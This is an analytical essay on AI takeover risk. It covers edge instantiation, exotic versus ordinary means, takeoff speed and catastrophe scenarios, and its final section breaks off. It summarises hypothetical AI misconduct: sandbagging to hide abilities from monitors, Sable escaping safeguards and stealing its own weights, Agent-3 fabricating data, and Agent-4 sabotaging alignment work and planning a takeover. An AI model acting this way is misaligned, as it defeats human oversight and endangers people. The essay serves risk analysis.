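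Instrumental efficiency is useful for rejecting bad predictions. Suppose someone predicts that a system whose goal is to make paperclips will follow plan X, and a critic can see that plan Y would make more of them. If the system is efficient, it will not choose X unless Y has a flaw the critic missed or X is better than it looks. So expecting a superintelligence to overlook something obvious is not a good reason to feel safe.

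No known agent is efficient in this sense outside very limited domains. Companies certainly aren't, since their share prices often rise when they dismiss a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find a better move by looking at the board, but not relative to humanity as a whole. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of about 3700, over 800 points above the human record, and shows a position that people can easily see is a draw but Stockfish misjudges. A system can therefore be far better than every human at something and still make mistakes that humans can spot.

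A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. An AI system that is cleverer than humans in some ways could be dangerous long before it is at least as good as them in every way. A reply conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker assumption would do. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* adds that a system is much less likely to be efficient early in its growth. The first dangerous systems may therefore miss plans that a human would notice.

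An efficient agent's plan need not be novel, either. Efficiency sets a minimum on how well the plan works. If the best available plan is one that humans have already thought of, an efficient agent will use it.

### Optima at the edge

Some outcomes may look strange even when the means are familiar. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes how the solution that maximises an agent's score tends to be an extreme case that people would consider weird. Suppose someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, with no reward for extra water. If the agent is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can raise this to 99.99% by building helpers that keep pouring in case somebody removes some water, and the workplace floods as a result.

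Forbidding one extreme tends to produce another. If the agent is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can build helpers that weigh less than 50 kilograms in total and let them move the rest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that when an agent maximises some features of the world, it tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. An agent that cares only about human safety, for example, would reduce human freedom to nothing.

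Whether the best solution is an extreme one depends on the problem. Cook, in a blog post on engineering rules of thumb, points out that when the goal and the constraints are all linear, the optimum always lies at an extreme point. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two jobs, one yielding three units an hour and the other two. To maximize its total yield, it should spend all 100 hours on the first. If returns diminish, so that the jobs yield three and two times the square root of the hours spent on them, the best split is about 69 hours and 31. This fits the spacecraft designers' maxim, which Cook discusses, that the best design in nature is nearly always somewhere in the middle. But diminishing returns don't protect anything the score leaves out. If neither job's yield depends on how much noise the agent makes, the agent has no reason to keep the noise down.

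Edge instantiation and uncontainability make each other worse, because an agent that searches more widely can find extremes that nobody thought to forbid. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to see human smiles. While it is weak, its only option may be to make people happy, so its designers conclude that it works. Once it is more capable, it might fill the universe with microscopic smiling faces. That would take very exotic means, whereas flooding the workplace took only water and a lot of pouring. An extreme outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the method was exotic.

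### The Riemann hypothesis and the solar system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme example in *Superintelligence* (2014) of an AI system whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. More computing power would improve the system's chances of finding an answer, so it turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

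The system could do this without hating anyone, because its goal gives value only to the answer, and the matter in a planet or a person could be used for calculations instead. Arbital lists matter, energy and computing hardware among the resources that would help with nearly any goal. Finding a proof might not stop the system, since it could never be completely certain the proof was correct. Like the agent with the cauldron, it could always use more hardware to reduce even a very small remaining doubt.

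The system in Bostrom's example could be running a method that any mathematician would recognise, on an extraordinary number of computers. Taking planets apart would require engineering that nobody has, but Bostrom's point doesn't depend on how the system does it.

His story also depends on a prediction about means. If almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources, people can foresee that a superintelligence might try to acquire them. Yudkowsky's claim that humans cannot foresee its methods therefore applies much more to the details of a plan than to its general direction. A person in the 10th century could not have foreseen the air conditioner, but might have guessed that cooling a house would involve removing heat from it.

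### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on the same distinction between details and direction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their examples. It is very safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. An ice cube dropped into hot water will certainly melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Yudkowsky and Soares call such predictions "easy calls".

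They think it is very easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. Their best guess is that it would use "weird technology" that people did not think was possible, and they compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, says the details of the distant future are almost impossible to predict, but it is easier to predict that some intelligence will eventually put most of the universe's matter to use. They apply the same reasoning to when AI will overtake humans, writing in a passage quoted by *Book Review* that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints".

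Physicists can be confident that an ice cube will melt because they can show that nearly all possible arrangements of its molecules are ones in which it has melted. In a lottery, anyone can count the tickets and see that a given one will almost certainly lose. Nobody has a comparable way to count the possible conflicts between humans and a superintelligence and find that humans lose nearly all of them. The two examples show that we can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but someone still has to show that this applies to a conflict with a superintelligence.

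Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. MIRI needs the second claim to conclude that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that easy calls sometimes fail. Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, survived a plane crash in 1972, when her death would have seemed an easy call.

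The Aztecs are a doubtful example of defeat by incomprehensible means. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that the conquistadors did nothing magical to defeat them. Although guns were new to the Aztecs, any Aztec general would have understood much of the strategy, because Hernán Cortés depended heavily on alliances with local peoples who already hated Aztec rule.

### From unforeseeable to exotic

All exotic means are hard to foresee, but so are many ordinary ones, such as a winning line in chess. People's inability to predict a superintelligence's plan therefore doesn't show that the plan will depend on facts they lack.

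Suppose 100 plans would achieve some goal, and exotic plans are neither better nor worse on average than ordinary ones. The chance that the best plan is exotic is 10% if 10 of the plans are exotic, and 90% if 90 are. People would be equally unable to name the best plan in both cases. Their ignorance justifies being uncertain about the means, but they would need to know something about the range of available plans to judge whether the means are likely to be exotic.

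*AGI Ruin* makes this gap easy to miss. Yudkowsky argues there that any plan powerful enough to save the world must use something the AI system knows and we don't, if only the fact that a certain series of actions would work. This is true, but it is also true of every good move by a chess program. The air conditioner depended on unknown laws of nature, which is a much stronger condition. He concludes that humans could not check such a plan before carrying it out. That follows much more clearly if the plan depends on unknown laws. If people merely failed to think of the plan, they might be able to check it well enough once they saw it, as a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found.

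Yudkowsky's usual example of exotic means is nanotechnology. *AGI Ruin* presents it as a lower bound on what a powerful system could do, and *If Anyone Builds It*, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, uses living cells as a guide to what is possible. How quickly anyone could develop such machinery is a separate question. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguishes forecasting from exploratory engineering, which works out what would be possible under assumptions that may never hold. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story is best read as exploratory engineering. A superintelligence might choose another route even if the story has no flaw, so finding a flaw would not show that humanity is safe.

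A superintelligence might use exotic means because a system that searches far more widely than humans, in domains they understand badly, should sometimes find facts they have missed. But finding new facts usually requires experiments, and a plan that depends on untested physics might fail. Arbital suggests that a system in conflict with humans would avoid striking until it was nearly certain to win. Such a system might well prefer methods with a long record of success, such as bribery and stolen passwords. Exotic means seem most likely from a system that has had time to build a large lead over human knowledge, and less likely from the first system capable of serious harm.

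### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

How large that lead could be depends partly on how fast AI improves. *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of the book from September 2025, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a radical discontinuity, in which AI goes quickly from below human level to far above it, and that they barely defend this. By her count, the introduction gives fast takeoff two sentences. She notes that progress has followed fairly predictable trends, and that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there. If progress is continuous, she argues, humanity gets more than one attempt at controlling advanced AI and can learn from failed attempts.

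Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The book's extinction story deliberately uses an AI system that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He adds that continuous progress can be very fast. His main point is that practice on weaker systems is practice on an easier problem. He compares the situation to an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers would have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one chance. Similarly, people can learn useful things from an AI system that tries to take over and fails, but they gain no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

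Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the first critical attempt. But Collier's objection still counts against the book's near-certainty, because the chance of succeeding on that attempt depends on how closely the earlier, weaker systems resemble the system used in it.

It counts even more against exotic means, because humans who can study each system's discoveries as they appear will never face a gap like the one between the 10th century and the 20th. Harms's reply doesn't show that there would be such a gap, but it doesn't need to, because a superintelligence could also defeat humanity by ordinary means. But someone who defends the book this way can no longer use the examples of the air conditioner and the Aztecs to explain why humanity would lose. They have to argue that systems using methods humans understand would be too fast, too numerous or too well placed to stop.

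## The argument that powerful abilities arrive step by step

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it far outpaced everyone else. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to build tools that help it build better tools. It also plans to keep its main improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

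Hanson thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to an audience of a thousand. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret cuts itself off from most of that community.

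When quality depends on many small insights, competitors also tend to stay close together. Suppose several firms make lawnmowers, and a single design choice either adds 10 points to a mower's score or subtracts 10. If each firm has an even chance of choosing correctly, about half the firms will be 20 points ahead of the others. If quality depends instead on 100 independent choices that each add or subtract 0.1 points, the scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and a lead of 20 points is practically impossible. Hanson called designs that depend on one large choice lumpy. He also expected leaks of information to keep competitors close. He thought leaks were the main reason that the winners in farming and industry were less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival.

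Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. His tools helped people write and share documents, but people still did the thinking, no faster than before. An AI system that did research would be improving the system that does the inventing. Yudkowsky called this recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought that recursivity, and the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

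### The comparison with human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees diverged roughly six or seven million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. Yet humans have walked on the moon, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change in how a mind works can produce an enormous change in what it can do, and that AI systems may cross a similar gap.

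Christiano thinks Yudkowsky applies this comparison badly. People who agree with Christiano often argue that evolution selects for surviving offspring, and that skill at engineering did little to help the ancestors of chimpanzees produce them. Large improvements in engineering ability may therefore have been easy to make for millions of years without any selection pressure to make them. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful abilities at every stage. If a small change would make a system much better at engineering, someone will probably find it while the system is still weak.

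Humans also spent most of their history without farming, cities or writing. Anatomically modern humans existed about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut therefore comes from knowledge that people accumulated and taught one another. AI systems learn from a large share of that knowledge, so they already have part of this gain. They may still benefit more from sharing knowledge than humans did, because a human child has to start from the beginning, while developers can, as Genewein and colleagues point out, copy a system along with everything it has learned.

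Yudkowsky argues that progress can be smooth on a graph and still surprise everyone. Hominid brains, for example, grew over two or three million years. Someone who measured skulls throughout that time would have seen a trend, but could not have told from the graph how large a brain spaceflight would require.

### AI as a growing set of services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, disagrees with Yudkowsky in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a particular kind of task within limits on time and resources. Some of these services can help develop AI by designing, training and testing systems. As they take over more of this work, developers can produce new services faster. Progress could speed up greatly without any single system that rewrites itself or has long-term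 goals of its own.

Suppose a hospital group wants a new antibiotic. One AI service searches the literature, another proposes molecules, a third predicts side effects, and a fourth plans the laboratory tests. Developers replace each service whenever they have a better one. After some years, the collection may outperform every drug company, although nobody could say which replacement made it superhuman. It might also design drugs that work in ways no chemist understands. On Drexler's view, then, AI could achieve goals by methods people don't understand, even though such abilities are unlikely to arrive suddenly.

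The weak point in this picture is its assumption that the services would stay limited. Human supervision is slow and expensive, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to push developers towards autonomous agents. They also describe how AI systems that work together could form a "group agent", such as a fully automated company, with aims that none of its members has. The hospital's four services might behave like such a company if someone put a fifth service in charge of them and told it to maximise sales.

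### Christiano's case

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that a magically powerful AI system with the wrong goals would bring the rapid doom that Yudkowsky describes. But he thinks it is a mistake to imagine such a system arriving in a world otherwise like ours. By the time any AI system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, other systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, people would have much better science and many other AI systems to help them defend against the nanotechnology.

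A system might hide its gradual progress until it was ready to strike. Christiano replies that training selects against such systems. Developers adjust a neural network so that it scores better on its training tasks. A system that holds back scores worse than it could, so the adjustments tend to remove whatever makes it hold back. He therefore expects systems to perform a series of weaker feats before any system can build nanotechnology.

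This argument covers only the tasks that developers train systems on and can grade. A system could do its best at programming, where there is plenty of training data, and fail on purpose at something its training hardly touched. It would struggle to hide all the abilities that nanotechnology requires, because developers already want AI systems to be good at chemistry and engineering. An ability to mislead the people who monitor it might be much easier to hide, since few developers train a system to do that as well as it can.

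Christiano also rejects the idea that an AI system becomes vastly more dangerous once it is smart enough to improve itself. He expects AI systems to do AI research much as humans do, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and trying modifications. He expects them to do a little of this well before they can double the pace of research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also be able to speed up alignment research.

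But AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. If an AI system makes training 10% cheaper, a computer can measure the saving. If it proposes a way to make AI systems honest, researchers may find it hard to tell whether the method works or merely produces systems that appear honest. Training AI systems on automatic scores would then improve their capabilities research faster than their alignment research. Christiano's argument shows that AI systems will probably help with alignment before the most dangerous period, but not that they will help enough.

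Developers can't train a system for a large project, such as building a nanotechnology industry, by letting it attempt the whole project a million times and grading the results. Christiano expects them to train systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those systems in large projects. A system might learn to predict chemical reactions, design single components, write control software and check other systems' work. Many humans would take part at first, and AI systems would gradually take over their jobs. Anyone involved would see the abilities developing long before the industry existed.

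Finally, Christiano considers it very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things about the world that humans do not, as Yudkowsky expects. This is partly because AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting what humans write. They may also build up scientific knowledge by a process that humans would recognise as science. Most importantly, they are fast and cheap. A thousand copies of a competent researcher, each working ten times as fast as a human, would do 10,000 years of research in a year without needing any idea that humans could not understand. Systems like these could transform the world before any system needed methods beyond human understanding.

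Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and some are little more than a different guess. He mostly claims that Yudkowsky is overconfident, which is much easier to defend than the claim that progress will certainly be gradual.

### How a small gain can have a large effect

Nuclear chain reactions show how a small change can have a very large effect. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. A reaction that starts with a million splits has about 43 in the 1,000th round after that if each split causes 0.99 further splits on average, but about 21 billion if each causes 1.01. AI research might cross a similar threshold if each improvement in an AI system allowed it to make slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

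The effect is sudden, but k can rise gradually. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942 measured the neutrons as they added layers of material, and they predicted when k would pass 1. AI research also differs from a pile of uranium because human researchers already keep it going. AI help speeds up their work, which makes a sharp threshold less likely.

However, a faster kind of progress could still abruptly replace a slower one. Suppose AI ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate of 10% times its current level. The rate is 10% at level 1 and 20% at level 2, which ability reaches after five years. After ten years the formula gives infinite ability, so it must fail before then. Now suppose that at level 2 a new kind of AI system, designed for AI research, overtakes the old kind and grows ten times as fast at any given level. Ability does not jump that day,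 but the growth rate rises from 20% to 200% a year, and the time until the formula gives infinity falls from five years to six months. Someone who had extrapolated the old curve perfectly would still get that date wrong by more than four years.

Long tasks can also turn a small gain in skill into a large gain in results. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by November 2026. If each job consisted of 100 independent steps that all had to succeed, reliability on each step would only need to rise from about 96.2% to 99.1% to produce this gain. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of measure. But the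 jump from 2% to 40% would still matter to a customer who pays only for finished jobs, and a similar jump in the success rate of 100-step cyberattacks would matter to their victims.

Slow adoption could also hide a smooth trend. Christiano expects people to use each generation of AI widely before the next one arrives, so its abilities would be visible in the economy. Yudkowsky expects important advances that have little economic effect at first. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and businesses take 18 months to adopt a new system. The systems inside the laboratories would then have about 30 times the effective compute of the systems most businesses use. Laboratory staff might see abilities arrive gradually, while the same abilities surprised everyone else.

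### What past technologies show

The research group AI Impacts looked for large jumps in 38 historical technology trends. It found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. One was the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was several times the size of any earlier ship. Another was the atomic bomb, which released far more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives. The group studied many of these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so such jumps are presumably rarer in technology as a whole.

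The steamship *Great Eastern* was too big for the passenger trade and lost its owners a great deal of money, while the atomic bomb changed how wars end. A jump on a graph is therefore weak evidence of how much it will matter to people. Someone who used all ten events to estimate the chance of a jump in dangerous AI abilities would be including at least one commercial failure.

The first aeroplane better supports the view that prototypes start out weak. On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and their longest that day lasted 59. The new technology was nearly useless for transport, and aeroplanes needed decades of investment before they could compete with trains and ships. Christiano thinks this lack of usefulness is also why so few people were working on flight. When a field is already valuable, many people look for improvements, and they usually find the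 small ones first. Measures that a large industry is trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, should therefore change more smoothly than measures hardly anyone cares about, such as the height of the highest flight.

He accepts that there is a first time for everything new, but thinks that AI has already had its equivalent of the Wrights' first flight. If so, today's systems are like the aircraft of later decades. Yudkowsky draws almost the opposite lesson from the same example. Earlier machines did not fly and the Wrights' did, and people could describe it as the next step in the history of transport only after they had seen it. He thinks the first AI system with truly general intelligence could appear in the same way.

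Unlike the aeroplane, the atomic bomb had no weak prototype. If a lump of uranium is too small, the chain reaction dies out and there is no nuclear explosion. The first test, in July 1945, released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, while the largest conventional bombs of the war weighed about ten tons. Three weeks later the United States destroyed Hiroshima with a bomb of a different design, which it had never tested in a full explosion. A technology can therefore be devastating the first time it works, if physics makes weaker versions impossible.

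The people who built the atomic bomb saw it develop gradually. Scientists split uranium in 1938, the Chicago reactor ran in 1942, and the project employed more than 100,000 people. The bomb surprised mainly people outside the project, because governments had kept the work secret. AI laboratories publish more than the bomb's builders did, but they also keep their best systems to themselves for a time.

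It is unclear how much evidence about ships and bombs should count in a dispute about AI. One view is that it should hardly count, because physics does not limit how much a new invention matters to people, and only facts about intelligence can show what an intelligent machine will do. The opposing view is that if jumps are rare in many unrelated fields, the rarity probably has a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is. Someone who found a large jump in one technology in 20 might start with a 5% chance of one in AI and then look for reasons to change that estimate. A strong reason would be evidence that general intelligence works on a quite different principle from today's neural networks, as an atomic bomb does from dynamite.

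Evidence about AI itself is more relevant, and on the whole it favours small steps. Genewein and colleagues report that AI training has become about three times as efficient each year for a decade, largely through many small changes. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, contributed less. But particular abilities can still jump while overall efficiency improves smoothly, as the sharp rise in cyber-attack ability in 2026 suggests.

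### Routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI could go from roughly ordinary human ability to superintelligence. These could happen at the same time, and progress on one could help the others.

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more compute and data to train larger models | Whether abilities keep improving, and how smoothly |
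| New methods | Researchers replace today's basic approach to building AI | What the new methods would be and what would limit them |
| Groups of AI systems | Many human-level systems divide up problems, as the staff of a company do | How well the abilities of groups grow with their size |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to develop better AI systems | Whether progress explodes, levels off early or does something in between |

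Scaling is the only route with enough past data to fit a forecast, and it is also the most likely to look gradual. A new method could cause a jump, and nobody can predict when one will arrive. Overall, the report guesses that society may face a series of transformative changes, rather than the one great change commonly imagined when AI reaches human level.

The strongest case for superintelligence by ordinary means is that many AI systems could work together as a group. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, developers could in principle run ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today. No copy would have to be a genius, but the copies would need good ways to divide up the work. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how many kinds of problem large groups can solve this way.

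The report also discusses seven possible bottlenecks. Developers may run short of good training data, or of the money, energy and chips needed for further growth. Current neural networks may be insufficient. Research may become harder as people use up the easy ideas. AI systems may be unable to form concepts that humans lack, and developers may be unable to measure abilities beyond their own. Finally, governments or companies may deliberately slow AI down, perhaps after an accident.

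The worry that research gets harder shows how uncertain these bottlenecks are. Keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s, an increase that took humans half a century to supply. If AI systems could do the work, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many of them at about the same cost after roughly 15 months. But more AI researchers would not speed up physical experiments.

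AI systems that cannot form new concepts might not discover exotic means of achieving their goals. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a current model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, systems trained on human writing might become enormously fast and knowledgeable without discovering the kind of facts that made air conditioning possible. This remains a hypothesis, and they suggest that systems might overcome the limit by learning from raw observations and experiments.

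A bottleneck can slow progress, but it can also produce a jump when somebody removes it. Suppose AI abilities stop improving for three years because researchers lack some method. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and spending, the available compute would grow about 50-fold in that time. Whoever found the missing method could use all that compute at once. So a long pause in visible progress would not necessarily be reassuring.

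### Why gradual progress can still end in disaster

Christiano has never argued that gradual progress would make AI safe. In 2022 he expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it in time. He also thought people might never all agree that AI had become dangerous, and might respond badly even if they did. AI systems could go from doing a tiny fraction of intellectual work to most of it within a few years.

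Gradual progress could lead to the abrupt coup that Christiano considers possible. Suppose AI systems slowly take over more of a country's programming, military planning and factory control. Each step adds only slightly to what they can do, and at first people could still stop them. Eventually the systems control so much that people no longer could, and a takeover that would have failed a year earlier succeeds in a day. Christiano thinks people underrate this risk because they keep replacing it with less dramatic stories.

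By November 2026 he had become much more worried. In lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because developers would not go that fast, but still considered it exceptionally high.

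He said himself that these numbers are personal judgements. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from mid-November, he said the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Estimates that change this much in two months are imprecise, but the change shows how strongly recent events had affected someone who had long expected steady progress.

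Christiano gave two main reasons. The first, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), was that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in AI research. He acknowledged that AI research is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but it also attracts far more money and attention. His second reason, quoted in thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), was data suggesting that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months. He added that his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to develop more slowly than it did.

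This is consistent with his earlier case for gradual arrival. A doubling in the pace of progress, if it holds, is a measurable change in a trend, and the systems he fears would still have weaker predecessors. But faster progress makes those predecessors less useful as warnings. If AI research sped up so much that ten years of progress took one year, a warning sign that would have appeared two years before a dangerous system would instead appear about ten weeks before it. Ten weeks may be enough to switch off one system, but it is very little time to invent a new method of alignment or negotiate a treaty.

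Faster progress also changes the value of leaks. Hanson thought leaks of information would help stop one competitor from dominating the rest. Christiano now worries that someone might steal a powerful system while its developer paused to make it safe. The theft would keep competitors close together, as Hanson hoped, but it would also give the developer a strong reason to stop being careful and make it harder for any competitor to slow down.

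Other researchers still expect more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agree that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that even the lower one is high enough to require a serious plan.

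If automating AI research could turn gradual progress into very fast progress, people should measure how much of that research AI systems do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains and possible jumps. It recommends frequent monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend, because annual assessments could come too late. It also suggests that planners reconsider their longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

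AI companies hold most of the data for such measurements. According to Infobae, Christiano complained that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent weeks at the AI company Anthropic examining private data on the pace of progress but could not publish the results. Their conclusion was similar to his.

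## Scenarios of catastrophe and the first signs each predicts

Anyone who wants to monitor AI for early signs of danger needs some idea of how a disaster would unfold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that people who warn of a sudden loss of control rarely describe the physical steps that would lead to catastrophe. They usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence. Several authors have tried to fill this gap with scenarios that describe one possible future step by step.

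### What a scenario can test

Writing a scenario tests whether someone can tell a coherent story of the future. An author who thinks an AI system would take over has to say where it runs, how it gets what it needs and why nobody switches it off. If the author can't find a plausible answer, something may be wrong with the theory. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote their story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people.

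A coherent scenario can still be very unlikely. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of coming true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step does not support the others. For example, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't show that people would be unable to stop it or recover from it.

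A catastrophe can be likely even if every specific scenario that leads to it is unlikely. If 20 mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that one of them will happen. So finding a flaw in one scenario, or finding none, is only weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Scenarios with dates at least let readers check the author's judgement later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021. He got many things wrong, but he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. This record is a good reason to take his forecasts of the AI industry seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his guesses about what a superintelligence would do.

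### Takeover by one AI system

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI system called Sable in three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the plot. Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

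Sable invents things people would not recognise only late in the story, after it has escaped human control. Until then it uses theft, hacking and disease, which people already understand. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the particular technologies in the last chapter are speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would approach the limits of what physics allows.

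On the day Sable's training ended, its developers could have noticed that it was thinking in a language their tools could not interpret well, and that it could solve the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when the book came out. People outside the company had less evidence. Intelligence agencies detected Sable's cyberattacks but blamed human hackers, and nobody connected the plague with AI.

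*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. This multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 50 in September. OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. Each system is a stronger version of the one before, so inside the company these abilities arrive gradually, although very fast. The public sees much less, because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. *AI 2027* says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than this.

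OpenBrain's staff see plenty of early signs. The training that teaches an early system to write code also makes it a good hacker. A later system, Agent-3, covers up its failures and sometimes fabricates data. Further training makes this rarer, but the researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. They then find that its successor, Agent-4, does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to the model, as though it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives considers the evidence, which is worrying but inconclusive, and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

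In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves its goals and gains power mostly by ordinary means. The successor gives officials excellent advice, lobbies for more freedom and trades favours. *AI 2027* notes that the story would still make sense if the system were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly keep control. By the end of 2028, the system's factories make a million robots a month, a pace that may be physically impossible no matter how intelligent the system is.

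In this scenario, the AI system that takes over does not attack until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Before then, people enjoy cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a treaty between the United States and China, and they grow more confident with each week that nothing goes wrong. The attack is the first sign that everyone would recognise, and it comes about two and a half years after the loss of control.

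### Winning by numbers

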